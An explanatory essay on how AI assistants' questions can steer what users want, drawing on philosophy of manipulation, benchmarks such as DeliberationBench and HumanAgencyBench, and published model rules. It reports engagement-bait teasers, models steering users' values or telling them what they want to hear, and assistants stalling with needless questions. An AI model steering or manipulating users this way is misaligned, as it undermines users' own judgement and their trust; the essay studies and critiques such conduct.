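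The blog post *engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* argues that the teasers came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before each conversation, rather than from training for engagement. Without a system prompt, the author asked several GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question that had often drawn teasers, and got no teasers in 450 runs. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seem to have appeared in several models at once, and the author could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. Retraining several models is unlikely to have caused such sudden changes.

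That is fairly good evidence that training isn't the whole explanation, though training may have affected how the models responded to the instructions. It doesn't show whether business interest played a part. Whoever at the company wrote the instructions may have wanted to keep people talking or to make the assistant more forthcoming, and the wording of the teasers fits either aim.

OpenAI says it doesn't try to maximise engagement. The Decoder reports that the company's test is whether people come back and feel they are making progress, and that it planned reminders to take a break during long sessions. Those reminders discourage long conversations, but an assistant that left things unsaid to give people a reason to return would still score well on a count of returning users.

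If a company did reward long conversations, training might teach a model worse ways to prolong them than teasers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people who form such attachments may write more anyway.

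Chatbots don't always ask more follow-up questions as people use them more. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of conversations with vulnerable users on three platforms, found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. It also seemed to probe less when users reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. The paper describes this as a failing, because a follow-up question can keep a distressed person thinking instead of brooding. If a company removed every question that lengthens a conversation, it would remove these useful questions as well as the teasers.

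## When is it acceptable for a question to change someone's mind?

No assistant could follow a rule that its questions must never change what the user wants. People often form a preference only while they are answering, and even a neutral question has to put one option first. The rule would also forbid useful influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Such a system would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

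The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't by itself justify deliberate influence. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear about a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. One could argue that the surgeon may therefore pick whichever wording leads to the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds to this kind of argument with a story about a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame for that bump, even though the others were unavoidable.

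### Three questions with different purposes

A singer has to choose between throat surgery and tablets. Her doctor asks, "What are you most afraid of?" She realises that she most fears losing her voice, and she chooses the tablets.

A salesperson asks a customer who came in for a basic laptop, "Which upgrade would you prefer, the bigger screen or the longer warranty?" The customer hadn't wanted either, but he picks the screen.

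A user plans to fly in the evening. Her AI assistant says, "Most travellers prefer the morning flight. Shall I book that one?" Now she wants the morning flight.

Each question changes what someone wants. The doctor's question may change the most, yet it seems the least objectionable, so whether a question is acceptable can't depend on the size of the change. It can't depend on the wording alone either, because a surgeon who wanted to operate could ask the same question, hear that the patient is afraid of getting worse, and dwell on that fear until she agrees. Klenk (2024) makes the same point in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* about the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or part of a harmless conversation.

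### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation gets round a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about how. One account is that it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising if they worked as people imagine, but none of the three questions, since all three people think before they answer. A looser version covers every influence that isn't a reason, such as smart clothes at a job interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It might also cover the doctor's question, because it appeals to the singer's fear for her voice, even though that fear is one of her best reasons to refuse surgery.

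The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that people do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the salesperson, because carefully comparing the screen and the warranty may distract the customer from asking whether he needs either.

Another account focuses on weaknesses. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as deceiving people or playing on some supposed weakness of theirs, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. The salesperson's question relies on the awkwardness of saying "neither", and the assistant's question may exploit the tendency to follow others. But following others is often sensible, especially for someone who doesn't know the route, so it isn't always a weakness.

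*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities and that the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition explains why people feel "played" when they find out. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly.

However, the customer knows the salesperson wants to sell him something, so on this account it is doubtful that he is being manipulated. Other open tactics seem clearly manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) mentions guilt trips, and Klenk mentions subscriptions that are tiring to cancel, where customers often know exactly what the company is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that defining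 manipulation as hidden makes it the victim's job to spot it, when it would be better to regulate the manipulator.

### When nobody knows what the system intends

These accounts mostly assume a person with intentions, and an assistant may not have any. Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore don't settle on one definition for AI systems. They describe four features that a definition could use and find a problem with each.

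| Feature | The assistant's question about the morning flight | Problem with using the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive: influencing people increases the system's reward in training | Present if training rewarded the answers it gets | A system may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate people without one |
| Intent: the system seems to plan how its behaviour will affect some objective | Unknown | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
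| Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them | Present, since the user can't see why it mentions other travellers | It is unclear how much people would have to know |
| Harm: the person would have been better off without it | Depends on whether her earlier or later wishes count | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

The doctor's question has none of these features, assuming the doctor gains nothing from either treatment. The salesperson has an incentive (a commission) and acts intentionally, but is only partly covert, and whether the question did harm depends on how useful the customer finds the bigger screen. The assistant's question is the hardest to judge because the intent behind it is unknown.

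*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute to an AI system the intentions of its designers, its users or the product it belongs to, or consider which effects were foreseeable, as the law does with negligence. If a company's tests show that mentioning other travellers raises morning bookings, the company can't call that effect unforeseeable.

We also don't always require a conscious intention before we call a person's behavior manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

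Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but its method wasn't chosen to show people their reasons. Someone can manipulate people without wanting to trick them, because not caring how the method works is enough. The same criterion can apply to a machine by asking what function its wording serves. Klenk gives the example of automated tests that adopt whichever version of a web page produces the most sales. That version may use a manipulative design even though nobody chose it.

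On Klenk's account, the remark about other travellers isn't manipulative if the assistant only copied it from human text and it wasn't selected for its effect on users. It is manipulative if training favoured it because it got users to say "yes", or if an airline pays for it, because the remark is then there to get an answer. Telling the user that airlines cancel fewer morning flights wouldn't be manipulative if the assistant mentioned it because it matters to the choice.

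| Manipulation is influence that | Doctor | Salesperson | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypasses reason | No | Not literally, though it diverts the customer's reasoning | Not literally |
| Plays on a weakness | No | Yes | Perhaps, if following others is a weakness here |
| Is intentional and hidden | No | Doubtful | Hidden, but perhaps not intentional |
| Aims at an effect and not at showing reasons | No | Yes | Depends on why it uses the phrase |

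Klenk's account seems the most useful for AI systems, because it is easier to investigate why training favoured a phrase than to identify a model's intentions. But the account may be too broad. People dress smartly for interviews because it improves their chances, not because it shows the employer a reason to hire them, and few would call that manipulation.

### Standards for acceptable influence

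One standard for acceptable influence is that the person would endorse it if they knew about it. This standard doesn't require a definition of manipulation. The singer would probably thank the doctor for asking about her fears. The laptop customer would probably be annoyed to learn that the salesperson had left out "neither" on purpose. The standard also rules out making a subscription tiring to cancel, since customers know about the trick and still object to it.

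Carroll and colleagues suggest applying the standard by asking users, after a change, whether they approve of it. But the change itself may have produced the approval. In the earlier example, an AI turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would be glad that it did. Asking beforehand would avoid this problem, but could hold people to wishes they have good reason to drop.

Another standard is whether the person would still hold the new preference after reflection. If the user has thought about cancellations and her plans for the evening and still wants the morning flight, the question may have done her no harm. But this standard covers only the result, not the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers. The student may be glad of it for the rest of her life, but it would still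 have been better to tell her plainly why the class was worth taking. Reflection can also fail to undo an influence. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people gave sincere reasons for preferring faces they had rejected.

A third possibility is to require the asker to have no stake in the answer. This standard separates the salesperson from the doctor, and a commission is often easier to check than a state of mind. But Susser and colleagues think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria manager to put healthy food at eye level, even if the manager gains nothing, because this takes advantage of a bias without people noticing. Someone with a stake, such as a surgeon paid per operation, can also ask a fair question. It is unclear what having no stake would mean for an assistant. The company might earn the same from both flights, yet training might still have favoured questions that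 steer users towards one of them.

### Comparing AI with fair deliberation

The remaining standard is that the influence should be like that of a fair discussion. It is the only one of the four that researchers have tried to measure on a large scale for AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with AI models to deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The citizens then read balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, the organisers ask the citizens for their views again.

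Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 people in the United States rate the proposals on one topic, talk to one of six AI models, and rate the proposals again. The models were all from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the people discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

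About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, and this link was statistically significant for both sets. People who had talked about travel showed no clear link, but that group was only a third as large, which makes a link harder to detect.

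The AI conversations didn't bring people's views closer together as the polls had. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, though that growth wasn't significantly different from the travel group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

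The results are mildly reassuring about the direction in which these models move political opinions. They are weaker evidence about the method, since a model that frightened people into supporting the right proposals would also match the polls. Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI may change minds in a different way, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target. A model might also be right to differ from a poll if it has information the participants lacked. The polls aren't perfectly neutral, because someone has to choose the briefing material.

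The standard is harder to apply to personal decisions, such as whether a particular singer should have throat surgery, because there is no deliberative poll on them. We could imagine the singer talking to patients who had chosen each treatment and to doctors who disagreed, but we would have to guess what she would decide. The experiment also measured whole conversations, so it doesn't show what the models' questions contributed.

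### Practices that change minds by asking

Socratic questioning gets people to examine their beliefs by answering a series of questions. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy says he would double the length of the sides. Socrates then gets him to count how many of the original squares would fit into the new one, and the boy finds four.

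Many of Socrates' questions are leading, and the boy never asked for the lesson. The change of mind still seems legitimate, because the boy can check each step himself by counting squares, and he would find the same mistake whoever questioned him. Questions about what someone wants rarely allow this. For example, a user has no similar way to check whether she should want to reach London before dinner.

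The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a counselling method for people with drinking problems. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. She often asks the client to rate how important it is to him to drink less, on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says four, she asks, "Why a four and not a one?" To answer, he has to give reasons for drinking less. The question is deliberately one-sided, since "Why not a nine?" would have led him to give reasons for carrying on as before.

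A gym salesperson could ask, "How much do you want to get fit, from 0 to 10? Why not lower?" and then offer a year's membership. The technique is the same, but the visitor only came to ask about prices, and the salesperson succeeds if the visitor signs, even if she never exercises.

If the client consents, the one-sided question is part of a service she asked for. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. But a client who wants help with her drinking hasn't agreed to let the counsellor steer her decisions about her marriage. Her consent also means less if a court ordered her to attend.

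A shared aim makes the client's own goal the measure of success, so both sides can notice when the questions stop serving it. But a shared aim isn't enough without consent. If a man wants to drink less and his friend wants the same for him, the friend still isn't entitled to question him about it over dinner.

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) studied apps that help people pursue their own goals of eating better or exercising more. The researchers showed sample conversations to 13 adults in two focus groups. One participant said that a question about whether health mattered more than comfort just made them feel guilty. Another wanted the app to ask about exercise every time, even on days when they were tired, while someone else wanted it to move the session on such days without asking. A participant also said they would uninstall an app that continued after being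 told to stop. The groups were small and discussed fictional users, but their answers suggest that agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every question that might serve it.

### Should an assistant challenge a first answer?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write her resignation letter because she wants to open a café. The assistant could just write it, or it could first ask, "How long could you manage if the café made no profit?"

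The best argument for asking is that her first answer isn't necessarily more her own than her second. Her first answer may depend on what she happened to be thinking about that morning, and if the assistant accepts it without comment, the outcome depends on that too. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she contrasts it with the opposite vice of withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. Danry and colleagues also found evidence that questions can help people recognise bad arguments. The user can still tell the assistant to write the letter, so she loses only a little time.

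But she may have been thinking about the café for two years, and the assistant can't tell. She also has a right to take the risk. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after hearing that they're unwelcome is trying too hard to influence the other person, even if this isn't manipulation.

An assistant also talks to far more people than a friend does. A cautious friend might talk one person out of opening a café, but an assistant with the same habit could make millions of people slightly more cautious, and none of them would see the pattern. Switching assistants might not help much, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models they tested affected opinions.

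A challenge can also talk people out of good decisions. Suppose a share $p$ of users have a first answer that they would keep if they knew all the relevant facts. A challenge leads a share $g$ of the other users to a better answer, and a share $b$ of those with a good answer to give it up. If both kinds of change matter equally, the challenge does more good than harm when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,b$$

If 80% of users' first answers are good and the challenge corrects half of the others, it improves the answers of 10 users in 100. It does more harm than good if more than one in eight of the users with good answers also change their minds. But if the assistant asks only when it has found a specific problem, perhaps only 40% of the answers it challenges are good. If the challenge still corrects half of the bad answers, it does more harm than good only when more than three-quarters of the users with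 good answers give them up. This calculation ignores the annoyance of being asked, and it counts an answer as good if the user would give it after reflecting with full information.

An assistant can therefore reasonably challenge an answer when it knows something the user may not. If it has read her contract, it could say, "You would lose a £5,000 bonus by leaving before March. Do you still want to resign now?" She can check the contract, and she may well decide the café is worth more than the bonus. "Are you sure?" would express the same doubt without giving her anything to consider. If she says she still wants to resign, the assistant should write the letter.

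## How can harmful questions be detected and avoided?

A question that steers people usually looks ordinary in any one conversation. For example, a user who is asked "Would you like the morning flight or the evening flight?" and answers "morning" may have wanted that flight anyway. To find out whether the wording affects the answers, a developer has to give different versions of the question to many users and compare their choices.

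### Reversing the options

The simplest test is to change only the order of the options. Suppose an assistant asks 200 users to choose between two hotels, A and B, and names A first for a random half of them. Of the 100 users who see A first, 62 choose it, compared with 48 of the 100 who see it second.

The gap is 14 points, but some gap would appear by chance even if order made no difference. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the developer repeated the test. With $n$ users per order, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ choosing A, it is

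$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is about 7 points, so the gap is only about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one test in twenty. With 400 users per order and the same shares, the standard error falls to 3.5 points and the gap is about four standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

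A developer who tests twenty harmless questions with 100 users per order should therefore expect about one false alarm. A test this small can also miss real effects, since even with a true effect of 14 points, the gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3 points, the developer would need about 4,400 users per order. The larger test may be worth running, because 3 points is 30,000 people in every million.

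If nobody favours the hotel they read about last, the results mean that 48 users in 100 choose A in either order, 38 choose B in either order, and 14 choose whichever comes first. If some users do favour the last one, more than 14 choose the first, because the two groups' choices partly cancel out in the totals. The test can't identify the users whose choice depends on the order, or show whether they had a preference before the assistant asked.

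### Changing the wording and asking again

To test the question "Most travellers prefer the morning flight. Shall I book that one?", a developer could remove the first sentence for half of the users. Any difference in how many users accept the morning flight would come from the remark about other travellers. The developer could offer a third group the evening flight to see how much users' choices depend on which flight the assistant names. Telling a fourth group that most travellers prefer the evening flight would also be informative, but if that isn't true, the assistant would be lying to its users.

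A developer can also test a question by adding an option it leaves out. Suppose 25 of 100 users choose the train when it is on the list, but only 3 ask for it when the list contains just the two flights. Some of the other 22 may not have known about a convenient train. To check, the assistant could tell another 100 users that trains run on Friday, then offer them the two flights "or something else". If about 20 of them ask for the train, most of the gap came from missing information. If only 5 do, the short list discouraged people from asking.

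Because these tests compare groups, they miss individual changes that cancel out. To detect them, the developer has to ask the same people about their preferences in neutral words before the test question, soon after it and again a week later. The last answer helps show whether the test question changed people's preferences or only the answers they gave.

A company can roughly do that last step by checking its records to see whether users who saw one wording changed their bookings more often than users who saw another. If they did, the wording probably led some of them to choose flights they didn't want. Equal rates wouldn't show that the wording was harmless, since users whose preferences it changed would keep their bookings.

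A company could use the same experiments to find the wording that sells the most morning flights, so the developer should decide in advance what counts as success. The share of users whose answers match what they said they wanted before the question is a better measure than the share who say yes, although an assistant can score lower on it for passing on useful information that changes users' minds.

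### What simulated users and AI judges miss

Running these tests on simulated users costs little, but a simulated user with a fixed preference will probably give the same answer in either order, so the test will find no effect. If the user's profile doesn't mention flight times, the language model playing the user has to make up an answer. Its answers may depend on order, but not necessarily in the way people's answers do. A developer could check whether they match by giving the same test to a few hundred people.

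An AI judge usually reads one conversation at a time, so it can't detect the 14-point gap between the hotels or know what the user wanted beforehand. But it can pick out features that often lead people, such as a remark about what others choose, a recommendation without a reason, or a list with no way to say "neither". It could scan thousands of questions for these features, and the developer could then test the ones it flags on people.

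Some evidence suggests that AI judges rate replies about as well as people do. For *HumanAgencyBench*, 468 people rated 900 replies from AI models, and the researchers compared their scores with those of OpenAI's o3. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. However, the people were rating replies to somebody else's request, so neither they nor o3 had to notice an influence on themselves.

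Asking a model how it would behave isn't a good substitute either. The same researchers first tried multiple-choice tests, but the models chose answers that didn't match what they wrote when responding freely.

### Could the user have decided?

A developer can test for responsibility offloading by checking whether users' answers depend on the facts that should matter. Suppose an agent asks 200 shop owners whether they want a B-tree index or a hash index. If about half choose the B-tree whether or not their website needs one, the agent learns nothing from the answers. If it instead asks whether the site can close for ten minutes at 9 p.m., owners with busy evenings should refuse more often than owners who sell mostly at breakfast, which would show that they can judge the matter.

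The developer can also check whether the agent withheld a preference when it asked the owner to choose. To do this, the developer gives the agent the same problem in separate sessions and makes it choose without asking. If it picks the B-tree in 19 of 20 sessions, it should at least have told the owner that it favoured the B-tree. If it picks each index ten times, it may need to investigate further before it chooses or asks.

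Another useful test is to answer "I don't know". What should happen next depends on the question.

| Question | A good response to "I don't know" |
| --- | --- |
| "B-tree or hash index?" | Choose one and explain how to undo it |
| "Can the site close at nine tonight?" | Show her how many orders usually arrive then, and suggest a quieter time |
| "Do you want to apologise to your sister?" | Draft one version with an apology and one without, and let him compare them |
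| "May I delete the old orders?" | Leave them where they are |

When a user answers "I don't know", an agent that repeats its question leaves them stuck. If the agent immediately picks a suitable index instead, it probably didn't need to ask. For the last question, that answer doesn't give the agent permission.

### Scores for current assistants

HumanAgencyBench comes closest to comparing these habits across models. It has 500 tests for each of six behaviours. GPT-4.1 wrote the tests, 25 models each replied once to every test, and o3 marked each reply by deducting points for faults from a starting score of ten.

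Three of the behaviours are relevant. In the tests of clarifying questions, every request leaves out something crucial, and a model loses four points if its questions miss the most important gap. In the tests of value manipulation, the user has an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes, and must give up something like money to follow it. A model scores well if it helps the user make the choice by that value and badly if it steers them towards the money. The third set tests whether the model leaves important life decisions to the user.

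| Behaviour | Average | Highest and lowest results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% | 62.2–81.4% for GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; under 10% for 12 older models |
| Avoids value manipulation | 42.1% | Meta's models 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |
| Defers important decisions | 39.2% | Anthropic's models 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |

On important decisions, Google's models averaged 42.5%, Meta's 30.3% and OpenAI's 26.1%. Models from the same company could differ greatly, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

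The newest models asked far more questions than most of the older ones. The exception among the older models was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a limit on the length of the reply.

Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions to the user and worst at accepting unusual values. This may be because they push back more readily, which raises their scores on the first test and lowers them on the second. A model can score low for value manipulation without doing anything wrong. For example, if a user's preference for palindromes would cost them £500, a good adviser might mention the cost once and then help.

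The benchmark can't detect stalling, because every request in the clarifying tests needs a question. A model that always asked about the most obvious gap would score well but might be very frustrating to use. The benchmark also can't show what happens after the user answers, because each test covers only one reply. Its designers warn against treating it as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. They don't appear to have published results for any model newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

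### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that when a model can't tell what a user wants, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would. When it works as an agent, it should be more cautious and try to avoid irreversible mistakes.

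In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. They also tell Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way.

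Anthropic and OpenAI give similar advice on asking questions, and both leave the model to judge when a question is worthwhile. OpenAI gives more detail about agents. It wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. It also warns that asking people to confirm too many trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically, which fits the results of Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

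One of OpenAI's examples of good behaviour shows how hard harmful questions are to detect and avoid. A user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its plans, including non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. This takes only one question and lets the user see every assumption, but the user never mentioned a budget. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, even an arbitrary number affected what people were willing to pay, so a user who would have said $3,000 might accept $4,000. A single "yes" also approves the whole list, including anything the user skipped. The assistant could look up the likely cost first, show it, and ask for the budget separately.

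*Introducing the Model Spec* shows that OpenAI's first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The October 2025 version has a narrower rule that the assistant must never steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It counts selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. Under the newer rule, a model can still tell a user that airlines cancel fewer morning flights, even if this changes her mind.

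The newer rule covers other people's agendas less fully. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. But in another of its examples, the assistant is right to follow a shop's instruction to steer customers towards the shop's own products. A travel company might similarly tell an assistant to suggest an airline's flights because the airline pays the company a commission. OpenAI's rules also forbid the assistant to pursue hidden goals without disclosure and consent, but in some cases the company that built the product can consent instead of the user.

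Askell and Carlsmith describe flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and say that people should rely on Claude only in ways they would "endorse on reflection". They also let companies restrict and adjust what Claude does for their customers, but not override some of users' entitlements. Neither document's rules against steering would be easy to apply to something as small as an assistant always naming the morning flight first.

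OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 revision mainly added rules for teenage users. The revision of 18 August 2026 covers teenagers and false claims in users' messages, and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may discourage assistants from asking a question when they should admit that they can't do something. The summaries of both revisions mention no changes to the rules on clarifying questions or steering.

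Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six of OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. Compliance ranged from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking). The conversations cover 225 rules, with fewer than three conversations per rule on average, so they provide little evidence about any single rule. They also leave out agents that use tools, whose mistakes are often the hardest to undo.

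*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank possible responses. Ranking could discourage obviously leading questions, but it would be less likely to catch an effect that shows up only when someone compares hundreds of users' answers.

### Remedies that get in each other's way

Often the best remedy is for the assistant to state an assumption that the user can easily correct, instead of asking a question. For example, it could reserve the morning flight and tell the user it has done so. OpenAI introduced something similar in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking began showing users a plan they could correct while it worked.

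But a reservation also works as a preselected answer, and some people will leave it in place because switching takes effort. In the original flight example, this approach averaged 9.4 when switching cost 2 points, compared with 9 for asking. If a share $k$ of the users who want the evening flight don't switch, the average is

$$9.4 - 2.4k$$

So asking is better when the share of these users who keep the wrong flight is more than one in six. The assistant can lower that share by stating its assumption in the first line and letting the user change it with one word.

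A reversible first step limits the damage from a wrong guess without demanding much of the user's attention. When a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to archive them instead. OpenAI also prefers steps that the assistant can reverse itself to ones that the user would have to reverse. However, archived emails still take up space, so archiving doesn't help a user who wanted to free some. Other actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, but the assistant can usually show the user a draft first.

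Putting several questions in one message interrupts the user less often. Suppose each interruption adds 0.6 points of burden, and reading and answering each question adds 0.4. Three separate questions then total 3 points, while three in one message total 1.8. But the first answer may make the other two unnecessary. If that happens 80% of the time, it is better to ask the first question alone and send the other two together only if they still matter, which averages about 1.3 points. If it happens only 20% of the time, that approach averages 2.1 points, and one message is better. People are also more likely to skim long messages, so a request for permission to do something irreversible should be sent on its own.

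A recommendation makes a decision easier, but it also steers the user toward one option. Whether this helps depends on who knows more. Suppose half of the users follow whatever the assistant recommends and the rest decide for themselves. For the database index, an owner who picks at random is right 50% of the time. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, its recommendation raises the average to 70%. For the flight time, users who know what they want are right 100% of the time. If the assistant guesses correctly for 70% of them, its recommendation lowers the average to 85%.

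Assistants should recommend methods more readily than preferences, and in both cases give a reason that the user can check, such as "the evening flight was late on nine of the last ten Fridays". Even a good reason can sway the user too much if the assistant mentions only the facts that favour one side. When the choice is personal, the assistant could ask for the user's first thoughts before giving its own view, but this takes another message.

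Open questions lead users less than lists of options because users can mention things the assistant hasn't thought of. They also take more effort, since picking "morning" is easier than describing an ideal journey. Suppose the right journey is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, and the effort of answering subtracts 2 points for an open question and 1 for a list. If 20% of users want a train that isn't on the list, the list averages 8 − 1 = 7 points, because those users get the wrong journey. The open question averages 10 − 2 = 8, if everyone who wants the train says so. If only 5% want something that isn't on the list, the list is better, at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5.

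An easy compromise is to add "or would something else suit you better?" to the list. If half of the users who want the train then mention it, the average is also 8. Asking an open question first and offering options afterwards may be worth the extra effort for a holiday or a career decision, where people's first words can reveal what matters to them. It would usually be excessive for a choice between two flights.

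Random order would split the 14 users who take whichever hotel comes first evenly between the two hotels, but it wouldn't help any of them choose well. It can also make a list harder to use, because people expect flights in order of departure and prices from low to high. An assistant could keep the natural order for long lists and use random order when the options have no natural order, as with two similar hotels.

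Putting options in random order also conflicts with recommending one, since people expect to see the recommended option first. If the assistant has a good reason for its recommendation, it should probably put that option first and say why. Otherwise it should leave out the recommendation.

Zheng and colleagues found that people check an answer less carefully in the parts they were asked about. In their experiment, people kept 72% of the faulty paragraphs about those parts. Better wording of the questions won't solve this, so the assistant should check those parts against the user's original requirements before it presents the answer. If an automatic check caught half of the mistakes there, and people stayed as careful as before, users would end up with 36 of every 100 mistakes instead of 72. But a model may overlook the same mistake twice, so where possible the check should rely on something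 other than the model's judgement, such as a comparison of the delivery date with the deadline.

Any of these remedies becomes tiresome if the assistant overuses it. Limiting the number of questions helps only if the remaining ones are worth asking, and people will start to skim if the assistant adds reasons and warnings to every small choice.

### A bad exchange, rewritten

Suppose a woman in Edinburgh writes to her assistant, "Get me to London on Friday for my sister's birthday dinner at eight. I don't want to spend more than £150." The assistant replies, "Is this trip for business or pleasure?" She says it is for a birthday. The assistant then tells her that most people fly and asks whether she wants the morning or the evening flight. She chooses the evening one. It asks whether to book fare class K or V, and she picks K because it comes first. Finally, it asks, "Shall I go ahead?" and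 she says yes.

She had already answered the first question. The second steers her towards flying, leaves out the train and offers a flight that lands at 19:25, too late to reach the restaurant by eight. She can't judge the third, because nobody has told her that K is cheaper but non-refundable. Her final "yes" authorises a payment, although the assistant hasn't told her the price. If she misses the dinner, the record will show that she chose the flight, chose the fare and approved the booking.

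The assistant should have looked up the journeys before asking anything. It could then have written:

"Two direct journeys within your budget would get you to London on Friday in time for dinner at eight. The flight at 8:00 lands at 9:25 and costs £85. The train at 10:00 arrives at 14:20 and costs £62. Neither ticket is refundable. I've assumed you only need a one-way ticket. Which would you like me to book on your saved card, or would you prefer something else?"

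This is one question, and her answer will determine what the assistant books. It leaves out the fare classes and the flight that would make her late, but it includes the refund terms, which she needs to know. The journeys are listed in order of departure, so the flight still comes first. The assistant hasn't recommended either, because it doesn't know whether she would rather save £23 or have more time in London.

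Her reply will both state a preference and authorise a payment, which is reasonable here because the message gives the exact price of each ticket. If she writes "the train", the assistant should recheck the date, price and arrival time before paying. If the fare has risen to £95, it should ask again, even though £95 is still within her budget, because she agreed to pay £62 and might now prefer to fly.
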